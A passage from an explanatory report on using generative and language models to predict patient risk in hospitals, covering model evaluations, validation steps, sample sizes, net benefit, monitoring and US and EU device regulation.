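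The largest is Epic's Comet, since renamed Curiosity. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained it on the structured records of 118 million patients from Epic's Cosmos database (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). It uses the same kind of network as a chat model, but its training started from random weights, so it learned only from patients' records. It has up to a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models.

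Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models trained separately for each task, and it matched or beat them on most. For 30-day readmission, which general models have often predicted badly, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best task-specific model. Comet did worse than the task-specific models at predicting complications in people treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers do not know why.

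Comet also had the lower AUROC for five of six new diagnoses in the general population, possibly because of how it estimates risk. The researchers generated 60 futures per patient, so the smallest risk above zero that Comet could estimate was 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Each disease occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients. For someone with a real risk of 1.5%, there is a 40% chance that none of the 60 futures contains the disease. Many patients therefore tie at zero, which lowers the AUROC. The researchers suspect that generating more futures would help.

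Comet's predicted probabilities were well calibrated for how many visits patients would make in a year, but Waxler and colleagues did not check calibration within groups of patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 20 organisations are now validating the model, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. In *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, Yale researchers used past records of people sent home from emergency departments and found that Curiosity was better than a conventional model at predicting which patients would return and need admission. Epic promises to evaluate the model case by case before it enters daily use, but the problems with the first version of its sepsis model give hospitals good reason to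 test it themselves as well.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a generative model, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it, unchanged, on data from 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average AUROC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a comparable UK Biobank test, a small drop for a move to another country's health system.

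But Delphi-2M's predictions also reflected how UK Biobank collects its data. Hospital records were missing for some participants, and the model predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital record as for people who had none. Some of that difference only reflects whose records were available, though some may be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. For diabetes, the model did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which it does not use as an input.

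ETHOS, trained on MIMIC-IV, predicts death, ICU admission and long stays. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the model ranked patients by risk better than both early warning scores and a conventional machine-learning baseline, and that its calibration curves were good. They trained and tested it on patients from the same hospital.

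Risks from simulated futures also vary from run to run, much as a chat model's answers do. Renc and colleagues generated at least 100 futures per patient. If the model's underlying estimate is 8%, the standard deviation of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.027$$

or nearly three percentage points. Unlike a chat model's inconsistency, this error has a known size, and the hospital can reduce it by generating more futures.

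Generative models can transfer to other hospitals much less well than Delphi-2M did. *FlatASCEND* (2026) tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, without changes, on records from 208 other hospitals. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next event, rose to 776, which is roughly like guessing among 776 equally likely events. Laboratory results dominate the MIMIC records, while the new records contained many more diagnoses. Brief training on the new data partly restored the model's performance. *Clin-JEPA* cites another model, by Burkhart and colleagues, that also performed worse at a second hospital.

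A chat model could in principle simulate a patient's future too, without training on patient records. *EHRWorld* (2026) tested this by having language models generate hospital stays from admission to discharge. The general models' errors grew as the simulated stay went on, and larger models were not reliably better. Errors grew less in a model trained on the sequence of events in real patients' records.

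### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

All of these designs need a large set of records or labelled outcomes. A hospital that has neither can use the language model to extract information from the notes and enter it into an established risk score. The evidence for this division of work is strong because it shows where a chat model's errors arise.

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) tested 11 language models on SCORE2, a European formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers wrote 30 imaginary outpatient cases and separated three steps: finding the risk factors in the text, calculating the risk, and assigning the patient to one of three risk categories. Three cardiologists agreed on the correct categories. The study measured agreement with them by weighted kappa, where 0 is what chance would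 produce, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count more heavily:

| Who or what assigned the category | Agreement with the cardiologists |
|---|---|
| Individual clinicians (eight, pooled) | 0.52 |
| Best language model working alone (GPT-4o) | 0.69 |
| Ordinary program, using risk factors found by the language models | 0.85 to 0.90 |

The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99. Their errors were mainly in the calculation, and 10 of the 11 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. When an ordinary program did the calculation from the same extracted values, agreement rose for every model. With only 30 cases, the individual figures are imprecise (the interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.44 to 0.84), so the improvement across all 11 models is more convincing than any single figure. The program's result covers only the cases to which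 SCORE2 applies.

A calculator makes the fourth premise much easier to satisfy. The same inputs always give the same risk, and a clinician can check six extracted values against the chart far more easily than she can judge whether a predicted risk of 12% is right. Extraction errors still matter. SCORE2 uses about six facts per patient, so if 2% of extracted facts were wrong and the errors were independent, about one patient in nine would have at least one wrong input. Real notes are messier than cases written for a study, with blood pressures from several visits and smoking histories that contradict each other.

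The second and third premises now depend on the score. The cardiologists' categories came from the guideline, not from what later happened to patients, so the study cannot show that SCORE2 is accurate for any particular population. A language model that calculates a score correctly will still predict poorly if the score itself is poor. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score on about 705,000 patients in three health systems. The score had an AUROC of 0.815, but it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who overdosed or received a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year, and it underestimated the risk of those who had the outcome.

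The calculator can also be a much larger model. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a language model could get its risk estimates from Delphi-2M, much as chat models now search the web. But passing the calculation to a conventional model does not guarantee accurate percentages. The appendicitis system mentioned earlier did this, and its percentages were still too extreme.

### Sharing the prediction

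In some hybrids, both models influence the risk estimate. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis alert that hospital staff have used on real patients. A purpose-built network, COMPOSER, first scores every patient. If the score is close to the alert threshold, a locally run language model checks the patient's notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. This step reduced false alarms, and the system performed about as well on new patients as it had on past records.

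The design runs the language model only when a second opinion could change the decision, which costs less than running it continuously. The purpose-built model, COMPOSER, still handles most patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, the 2021 study of COMPOSER, reports an AUROC of 0.945 in the original emergency departments and 0.938 at another hospital, although the share of alerts that were correct fell from 20.1% to 13.4%. The hybrid's weakness is that the language model never reads the notes of a patient whose COMPOSER score is far too low, even if a nurse has written that the patient looks septic.

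A purpose-built model's predictions can also be given to a language model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, researchers trained conventional models on 767 lung cancer patients at a Beijing hospital to predict spread to the lymph nodes. They put each patient's predicted probability into a language model's prompt, along with the clinical details and the share of patients whose cancer had spread. The language model first made its own estimate, then revised it using those figures. The researchers repeated this five times per patient and combined the answers.

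The combination reached an AUROC of 0.781 and an average precision of 0.420, compared with 0.759 and 0.387 for logistic regression alone. The researchers tried three language models and four ways of combining the answers, and the best of many combinations tends to look better than it is. They also tested it only at the hospital that supplied the data. Telling a model the local outcome rate is easy and deserves a proper test, but this study measured how well patients were ranked by risk, so it does not show whether the percentages became more accurate. Because the language model produces the final risk estimate, that estimate can again depend on the wording of the prompt.

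### When a general model becomes purpose-built

A general model fitted to local outcomes counts as purpose-built, so its developers have to test it like any other purpose-built model, even if the general model has performed well elsewhere. A language model fine-tuned on records from 2,000 of a hospital's patients can overfit those patients, learn the hospital's recording habits and go out of date when treatment changes, just as a logistic regression can.

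The hospital also has to test the whole system. An embedding classifier depends on the program that turns codes into text, the version of the language model and the fitted weights, and changing any of these can change the predicted risks. A score like SCORE2 may have been validated for years, but with inputs that people entered. If a hospital uses a language model to extract those inputs, it has a new system, and the earlier validation didn't measure that system's errors.

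The best of these designs give little support for replacing purpose-built models with general ones, because they use a general model only to read records or represent patients and take their probabilities from a model fitted to outcomes.

Even recalibration, which fits only two numbers, makes a general model purpose-built, but only for the outcome it was fitted to. This is dangerous if staff get both fitted and unfitted predictions through the same chat window. A physician who has learned to trust the model's estimates of the risk of death, which the hospital has fitted and checked, could ask about readmission and get a percentage that looks the same but has never been checked against patient outcomes.

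## How to validate a model before it is used on patients

A hospital can test all four premises on its own patients before anyone acts on a prediction. The steps are mostly the same for general and purpose-built models, but some are harder with a general model. Collins and colleagues call this work "evaluation" instead of "validation" because no prediction model is ever permanently validated. A hospital can show only that a model worked for one purpose, in one group of patients, during one period.

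### The sequence of tests

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year wants a chat model to estimate, 24 hours after admission, each patient's risk of dying in hospital. It could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the intended use, including what staff will do when a patient reaches the decision threshold. Here, a senior doctor will review every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Until the hospital has chosen an action, nobody can say how many false alarms are too many.
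2. Freeze the model version, the prompt, the settings and the program that turns the record into text. A test result applies only to the combination that produced it.
3. Check for leakage by asking of each item in the input whether staff would have had it at 24 hours.
4. Run the model silently, so that it makes predictions for current patients but nobody treating them sees the results. A bad prediction then harms no one, and the predictions cannot change the outcomes used to judge them.
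5. Compare the model with the score the hospital already uses, a simple regression fitted to local patients, and a baseline that involves no model. An AUROC of 0.85 is no reason to switch if the existing score reaches 0.86.
6. Check calibration for all patients together and then for subgroups, because staff will act on the percentages and an error in one group can hide in the average.
7. Run the same records several times and count the patients who cross the threshold in some runs but not in others. Their care would depend on chance.
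8. Let staff see the predictions in a prospective study that measures what happens to patients. Even accurate predictions do no good if staff ignore them or have no useful treatment to offer.
9. Keep monitoring the model, with limits set in advance for recalibrating it or switching it off, because patients, treatments and software all change.

The cheap steps come first, so that the hospital can reject a bad model before spending much on it. The hospital should also decide before the silent run what result would count as a failure, because people who have worked on a project for six months can usually find some measure on which it passed.

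Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to set the threshold for acting on a prediction by discussing the benefits and harms with clinicians and patient groups. Researchers should not derive it from the data.

### What a silent run can reveal

A silent run guards against both leakage and contamination, because the outcomes have not happened yet. Testing on old records can also overstate a model's accuracy in smaller ways. For example, a blood test dated 8 a.m. may not have appeared in the record until noon, and only a silent run would show that the model had to make predictions before noon without it.

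RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, checked Epic's deterioration model locally before relying on it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee at its main hospital looked at how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. The team adjusted the system because it was too sensitive, then settled on three alert levels, with red for scores of 60 or more. It also decided to send alerts to the rapid-response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. The team could not have settled any of these questions from an AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

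A chat model can also refuse to answer, skip a patient or return words where the software expects a number. Kuo and colleagues checked for such failures in their brain-haemorrhage study and found none in 435 patients with any of the four prompts. If failures occur, the hospital should count them against the model, because leaving those patients out would make the test easier than real use, especially if the longest and messiest records cause most of the failures.

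For step 5, every model has to make predictions for the same patients, because AUROCs from different groups of patients are not comparable. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) did this at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System when they compared three proprietary AI warning scores with three simple public ones. A locally fitted regression can use the same labelled outcomes as the calibration check. For a yes-or-no outcome, the baseline gives every patient the average risk. For a score that changes over time, the baseline assumes no change, and this matched or beat DeepSeek's forecasts for knee osteoarthritis.

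### What is different about a language model

A vendor can change its language model without telling the hospital. The hospital can reduce this risk by running its own copy of an open model, or by using a dated version that the vendor promises to keep available. It can also detect changes by running the model on the same 200 old records every week and checking whether the answers shift by more than they usually vary between runs.

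A general model's training data are also mostly unknown. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) note in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* that the data used to train a model for one task typically reflect how common the disease is, whereas a language model may be used for tasks that its training data did not represent. Local testing is therefore more important for a general model, because there is no development study to rely on.

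The prompt is part of the model, so the hospital has to retest the model after editing the prompt. It also has to choose the prompt using one set of patients and test it on another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives an extreme example of the error that comes from using the same patients for both. If researchers fit a model to 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, and test it on those patients, its AUROC will typically be about 0.70, but on new patients it would be 0.50. Trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that does best on the test patients is a milder form of the same mistake.

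The hardest problem is that a chat model will answer questions about outcomes it has not been tested on. Yildiz and colleagues point out that even for models built to predict many outcomes, researchers still lack good methods for judging how useful the whole set of predictions is. A hospital can ask about several outcomes during one silent run, but each outcome needs its own labels and calibration check, and enough patients who had it. Approval should therefore name the outcome and the time horizon. The simplest way to enforce this is to have staff request risk estimates through a form that lists only the approved outcomes, instead of an open chat window.

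### How many patients a local test needs

A small test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

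The simplest calibration check compares the number of predicted outcomes with the number observed. If a share $\phi$ of $n$ patients has the outcome, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{\phi(1-\phi)/n}$. Suppose the hospital wants a 95% margin of error no larger than a fraction $d$ of the share itself:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{n}} \le d\,\phi \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}$$

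To estimate how often an outcome occurs to within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \times (1-p)/p$ patients, where $p$ is the proportion who have the outcome. If 2.6% of patients die in hospital, as in the MedJev tests, that is about 96 × 0.974 / 0.026, or 3,600 patients. If 43% had the outcome, about 130 patients would be enough.

A common rule of thumb instead counts patients who had the outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 and ideally 200. The table applies both methods to outcomes from earlier sections and to Riley and colleagues' COVID-19 example:

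| Outcome | Share who had it | Patients for a 20% margin | Patients for 100 outcomes | Patients for 200 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration with COVID-19 | 43% | 130 | 230 | 470 |
| Death in hospital after a brain haemorrhage | 19.7% | 390 | 510 | 1,020 |
| Death in hospital, all admissions | 2.6% | 3,600 | 3,800 | 7,700 |
| Return and admission within nine days of an emergency visit | 1.25% | 7,600 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

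Validating a model that predicts a rare outcome requires many patients because those who have the outcome supply most of the information. At a death rate of 2.6%, a thousand admissions include only 26 deaths.

Riley and colleagues treat the rule of thumb as a starting point, because the number of patients needed also depends on how widely the predictions spread and what the test measures. For the COVID-19 model, 347 patients were enough to estimate the AUROC, and 423 were enough to compare predicted with observed totals. Estimating the calibration slope required 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Even with 949 patients, the observed risks at a given prediction varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between simulated tests. Narrowing the slope's target interval by a third would have required 2,137 patients and brought a fairly small gain.

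The hospital in the example would need about nine months of admissions to observe 200 deaths. It would need nearly eight years to get the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients. A single hospital can therefore check calibration properly only for its larger patient groups. For smaller groups, it has to pool data with other hospitals or compare only the total numbers of predicted and observed deaths, and report that this is a rough check.

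Checking whether the model gives consistent predictions for the same records is much easier because it doesn't require patient outcomes. The hospital could run 500 records through the model five times and know within a day how many patients' predicted risk crosses the 10% threshold between runs by chance.

### Deriving net benefit

If one model misses fewer deaths and another raises fewer false alarms, evaluators can compare them by net benefit, which uses the risk threshold for acting to weigh missed deaths against false alarms. The AUROC and calibration curves don't show which model is better to use because, as *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) notes, they don't take the decision into account.

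Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a patient who will have the outcome, and $H$ the harm of acting on one who will not. Staff who set a threshold of $t$ are indifferent about a patient whose risk is exactly $t$, so for that patient the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

$$tB = (1-t)H \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

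If a model correctly flags $TP$ patients and wrongly flags $FP$ among $n$ patients, the total gain is $TP \times B - FP \times H$. Dividing by $n$ and by $B$ gives the net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A net benefit of 0.05 is as good as catching 5 patients in every 100 with no false alarms. Doing nothing always scores 0.

### Net benefit in the brain-haemorrhage study

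Kuo and colleagues did not report net benefit, but their published rates are enough to calculate it. Of their 435 test patients, 86 died. At a threshold of 50%, $t/(1-t)$ is 1, so each false alarm cancels one death caught:

| Model or policy | Deaths caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 50 | 17 | 0.08 |
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot and step by step | 77 | 115 | −0.09 |
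| ChatGPT, step by step | 77 | 123 | −0.11 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 83 | 154 | −0.16 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 85 | 216 | −0.30 |
| Alarm for every patient | 86 | 349 | −0.60 |

A negative value means that, given how the hospital weighs false alarms against missed deaths, staff would do better to ignore the model. Acting on the zero-shot percentages would be as bad as raising 16 false alarms per 100 patients and predicting no deaths. ChatGPT correctly predicted far more deaths than XGBoost, but at this threshold its extra false alarms outweigh that benefit.

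A 50% threshold is hard to defend in intensive care, though. It treats a missed death as no worse than one unneeded response, and most clinicians would accept several false alarms to catch one death. The negative values are also mainly a sign of inflated percentages. The two cut-offs that Kuo and colleagues report for the zero-shot prompt, 50% and 86%, divide the patients into three groups:

| ChatGPT's stated risk | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
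|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| 86% or more | 149 | 65 | 44% |

ChatGPT separated low-risk from high-risk patients well, but even in the top group fewer than half died. Recalibration would replace the stated risks with figures closer to those in the last column. It would also remove the negative net benefit. If a flagged patient's real risk is $p$, that patient adds on average

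$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is below zero only if $p$ is below $t$. A well-calibrated model flags patients only when their risk is at least $t$, so apart from chance, its net benefit cannot be negative. At a 50% threshold, a recalibrated ChatGPT would flag only some of the top group, or nobody, and its net benefit would be zero or a little more.

Recalibration would help much more at a lower threshold. At 16%, the cut-off Kuo and colleagues derived for XGBoost, each false alarm counts 0.19 as much as a death caught. XGBoost caught 71 deaths with 60 false alarms at this threshold, for a net benefit of 0.137. A recalibrated ChatGPT would flag roughly the two highest-risk groups, catching 83 deaths with 154 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.123. Flagging every patient would give 0.045. XGBoost's lead over ChatGPT is equivalent to only about 1.4 more deaths caught per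 100 patients. This estimate somewhat favours ChatGPT, because the same patients are used to recalibrate and test it.

### Decision curves and how sure to be

Because people disagree about the right threshold, researchers usually calculate net benefit at many thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. The plot also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Vickers and colleagues drew a decision curve for 740 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 192 had cancer. Using a model to choose men for biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. They estimated that most men's own thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful throughout that range.

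It is less clear how certain a hospital should be before it switches models. One view, which *Bayesian sample size calculations* also takes, is to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if the evidence only slightly favours it, because the hospital has to do something in the meantime. Vickers and colleagues accept that clinicians may want more certainty before a model replaces an established practice. This caution seems right for a hospital whose purpose-built alert already works, but the case for waiting is weaker if the hospital has no alert.

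### Whether predictions improve outcomes

Net benefit assumes that acting on a correct alert does some good, and only a study of patient outcomes can show whether it does. NEJM Journal Watch describes an encouraging trial of a purpose-built alert in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. Researchers randomly assigned some units to use a machine-learning warning system based on nurses' notes and observations. In those units 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Random assignment makes other explanations for the difference much less plausible. Earlier warning systems, based on measurements such as vital signs, had produced mixed results.

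Researchers can also estimate an alert's effect without randomising patients, by comparing those just above its threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except that one triggered the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, with 9,938 patients at one hospital. The alert and the teamwork around it were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This estimate applies mainly to patients near the threshold. It is also harder to interpret because the outcome includes rapid-response calls, which nurses and doctors may no longer need to make if they have already met over an alert.

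In the most recent large study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues examined automatic notifications at RWJBarnabas. Epic's model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and notified the rapid-response team when it reached the highest level. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals:

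| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a rapid-response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports an association, which does not prove that the notifications saved lives. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so differences between the patients explain part of the fall. RWJBarnabas was also finishing its move to Epic's record software around the time it introduced the model. The researchers attribute the fall to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications.

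All of these studies tested purpose-built models. A hospital that wanted similar evidence for a general model would need a trial of about 46,000 patients, half with the predictions and half without, to detect a fall in deaths from 2.6% to 2.2% with the usual 80% power. That is more than four and a half years of admissions at the example hospital, and the trial would take longer if it randomised wards instead of patients. A few hospitals could run the trial together, or one hospital could introduce the model ward by ward, much as Kaiser did hospital by hospital, and measure a more common outcome, such as unplanned transfer to intensive care.

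### Monitoring and reasons to stop

After the prospective study, the hospital still needs to know when the model has stopped working. Riley and colleagues' COVID-19 model, for example, was developed with data from 66,705 patients and performed well when tested on another 8,239, but it needed testing again after vaccines and new treatments arrived.

The limits should allow for ordinary chance. At the example hospital, a well-calibrated model would predict about 65 deaths per quarter, and chance alone would put the actual number between about 49 and 81 in 19 quarters out of 20. The hospital might set triggers like these:

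| What the hospital observes | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 49 or more than 81 deaths when the model predicted 65 | Look for a cause, then recalibrate if the ranking still holds |
| The number of alerts per week suddenly doubles | Check the records and the software the same day |
| An AUROC clearly below the silent run's for two quarters | Return to silent running and consider withdrawing the model |
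| Changed answers on the 200 fixed records | Switch the model off until it passes the tests again |

The staff who respond need a fallback, such as the score they used before, or they will be reluctant to switch anything off.

Successful alerts make monitoring harder. If the model correctly predicts 65 deaths and staff prevent 10 of them, the hospital records 55, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Recalibrating on those figures would lower the estimates for the patients staff are saving, and some might then fall below the alert threshold. Outcomes from the silent run do not have this problem, so they are worth keeping for comparison.

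### Could monitoring replace testing?

One can reasonably argue for less testing beforehand and more reliance on monitoring. If no model is ever validated permanently, the result of a long test before use starts to go out of date immediately. Language models change especially quickly, and a vendor may withdraw a version before a nine-month silent run is over. Delay also deprives patients of any benefit the model would have brought, which matters particularly where there is no existing score. And a silent run cannot show how staff will react to the predictions.

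A silent run reveals large errors as quickly as monitoring after launch does, without exposing patients to them. Either would show within weeks that a model predicts 12 times too many deaths, as MedJev did before recalibration. Smaller errors take equally long to find with both methods, because the margin of error depends on the number of deaths. After one month and about 22 deaths, the margin at the example hospital is still about ±42%, so a model that was 30% off could easily look accurate. Monitoring is also poor at detecting patients the model misses, because no alert prompts a review of their cases.

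A shorter silent run is easier to justify when the model prompts an action that is cheap and hard to get wrong, such as an extra nurse's visit, and the hospital watches closely after starting. The same is true of a minor update to a model that has already passed, if the hospital runs the old and new versions side by side. The hospital should not skip the silent run when an alert could lead staff to withhold treatment or send a patient home.

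### Reporting guidelines and the bias checklist

Several groups of researchers have written checklists that a hospital can use to plan its own tests or judge someone else's. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, has 27 items for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. The checklist is meant to help researchers report fully why they did a study, what they did and what they found, but a study that follows every item can still be badly designed.

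TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, extends the TRIPOD reporting guideline to language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Researchers should report the model's name, version and last training date, how they designed the prompt, and settings such as temperature. For a closed model, they should also give the date they ran it. Studies that forecast outcomes should explain where the probabilities and thresholds came from. Other items cover who will use the model, how much human oversight it will have, and what happens when the input is poor. Its developers plan to update the checklist regularly because the field moves fast.

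DECIDE-AI fits a later stage, the first small trial in which staff see the predictions, before a larger study of outcomes. Collins and colleagues list it as the guideline for early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, including safety and human factors (how people use the system).

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging studies, not reporting them. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The testing questions cover whether every input was available when the model would be used, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the researchers examined calibration, discrimination and net benefit. They also cover whether the test data kept the real mix of patients. Some researchers balance their data so that half the patients have the outcome, and a model can look well calibrated on such data but predict far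 too many deaths on a ward.

Nobody outside the company that built a general-purpose model can answer most of the checklist's 16 development questions, because they concern the patients, inputs and outcomes that the developers used. The 18 testing questions apply in full. Moons and colleagues cite reviews that found most studies of AI prediction models to be poorly conducted and at high risk of bias, so purpose-built models often fail the checklist too.

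### How much evidence exists for language models

Few studies of language models have come close to this sequence. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, or more than three a day. Eric Oermann, who also worked on the NYU tests, is one of the authors, and the team used language models to help sort the studies. They fell into three groups:

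| What the researchers used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style questions | 1,704 | 37% |
| Data from real patients | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. That count includes trials of any clinical use of language models, such as answering patients' questions, so fewer than 19 may have tested risk predictions. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. At a death rate of 2.6%, a sample that small would include fewer than one death on average. About two thirds of the models tested came from OpenAI, so there is much less evidence about models from other developers.

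Reporting was also poor. Yildiz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost none of the studies using language-model designs for clinical prediction cited a reporting guideline. The TRIPOD-LLM guideline came out only in January of that year, so later studies may do better.

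## Which laws require that validation

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring hospitals to test a risk model on their own patients before using it. But both regulate medical devices, which can include software. If a risk model counts as a device, its maker usually has to produce evidence that it works before selling it. Whether it counts depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

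### Intended purpose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis of disease. The label, instructions and sales material all count as evidence of that intent. US law has a similar concept, called intended use.

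If a company builds a sepsis predictor on top of GPT and sells it to hospitals, device law can apply because the company is selling software for a medical purpose. OpenAI sells GPT itself for general uses such as writing, programming and answering questions. A doctor could ask both products the same question and get the same percentage from the same underlying model, yet only the sepsis predictor might be a medical device. A disclaimer would not necessarily exempt a chatbot from device law if the company selling it also advertised it to hospitals for predicting sepsis.

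The distinction has a practical basis, because a company can test a product for a named use but not for everything someone might ask it.

### The US test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

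1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

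The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the FDA interprets the law. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to one issued on 6 January.

The 2022 guidance stated that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease failed the third condition, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA deleted that statement in its January revision. At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single risk score, provided that a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA could reverse this decision not to enforce the rules.

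Much now depends on how urgently staff have to act. These examples come from the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces:

| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement of device rules |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, from the same information | Regulated device |
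| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | No enforcement of device rules |
| Death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulated device |
| Deterioration, from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, with an alert | Regulated device |
| Sepsis, with an alert | Regulated device |

The FDA reasons that people who have to act quickly cannot check the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. But officials said at the town hall that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still meet the fourth condition, and that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

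Officials also said that software based on a large language model can meet the fourth condition if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends giving these professionals a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing inputs.

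A general-purpose model would have difficulty with this. One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device because its makers do not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up and independence of the development and validation data, or the main variables behind each recommendation. A hospital using a closed chat model could disclose the inputs, but it could not disclose the training data or confidently identify the main variables. Those gaps in what a clinician can find out would strengthen the case for treating the model as a device.

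MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that uses generative AI, the category that includes general-purpose language models.

### Predictive tools inside record software

A second set of US rules applies to companies that make electronic health record software. The federal health-IT office certifies this software. According to its parent department, HHS (2023), certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals. HTI-1, a rule the office published when it was called ONC (2024), requires developers to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply as part of certified software. These disclosures are known as model cards.

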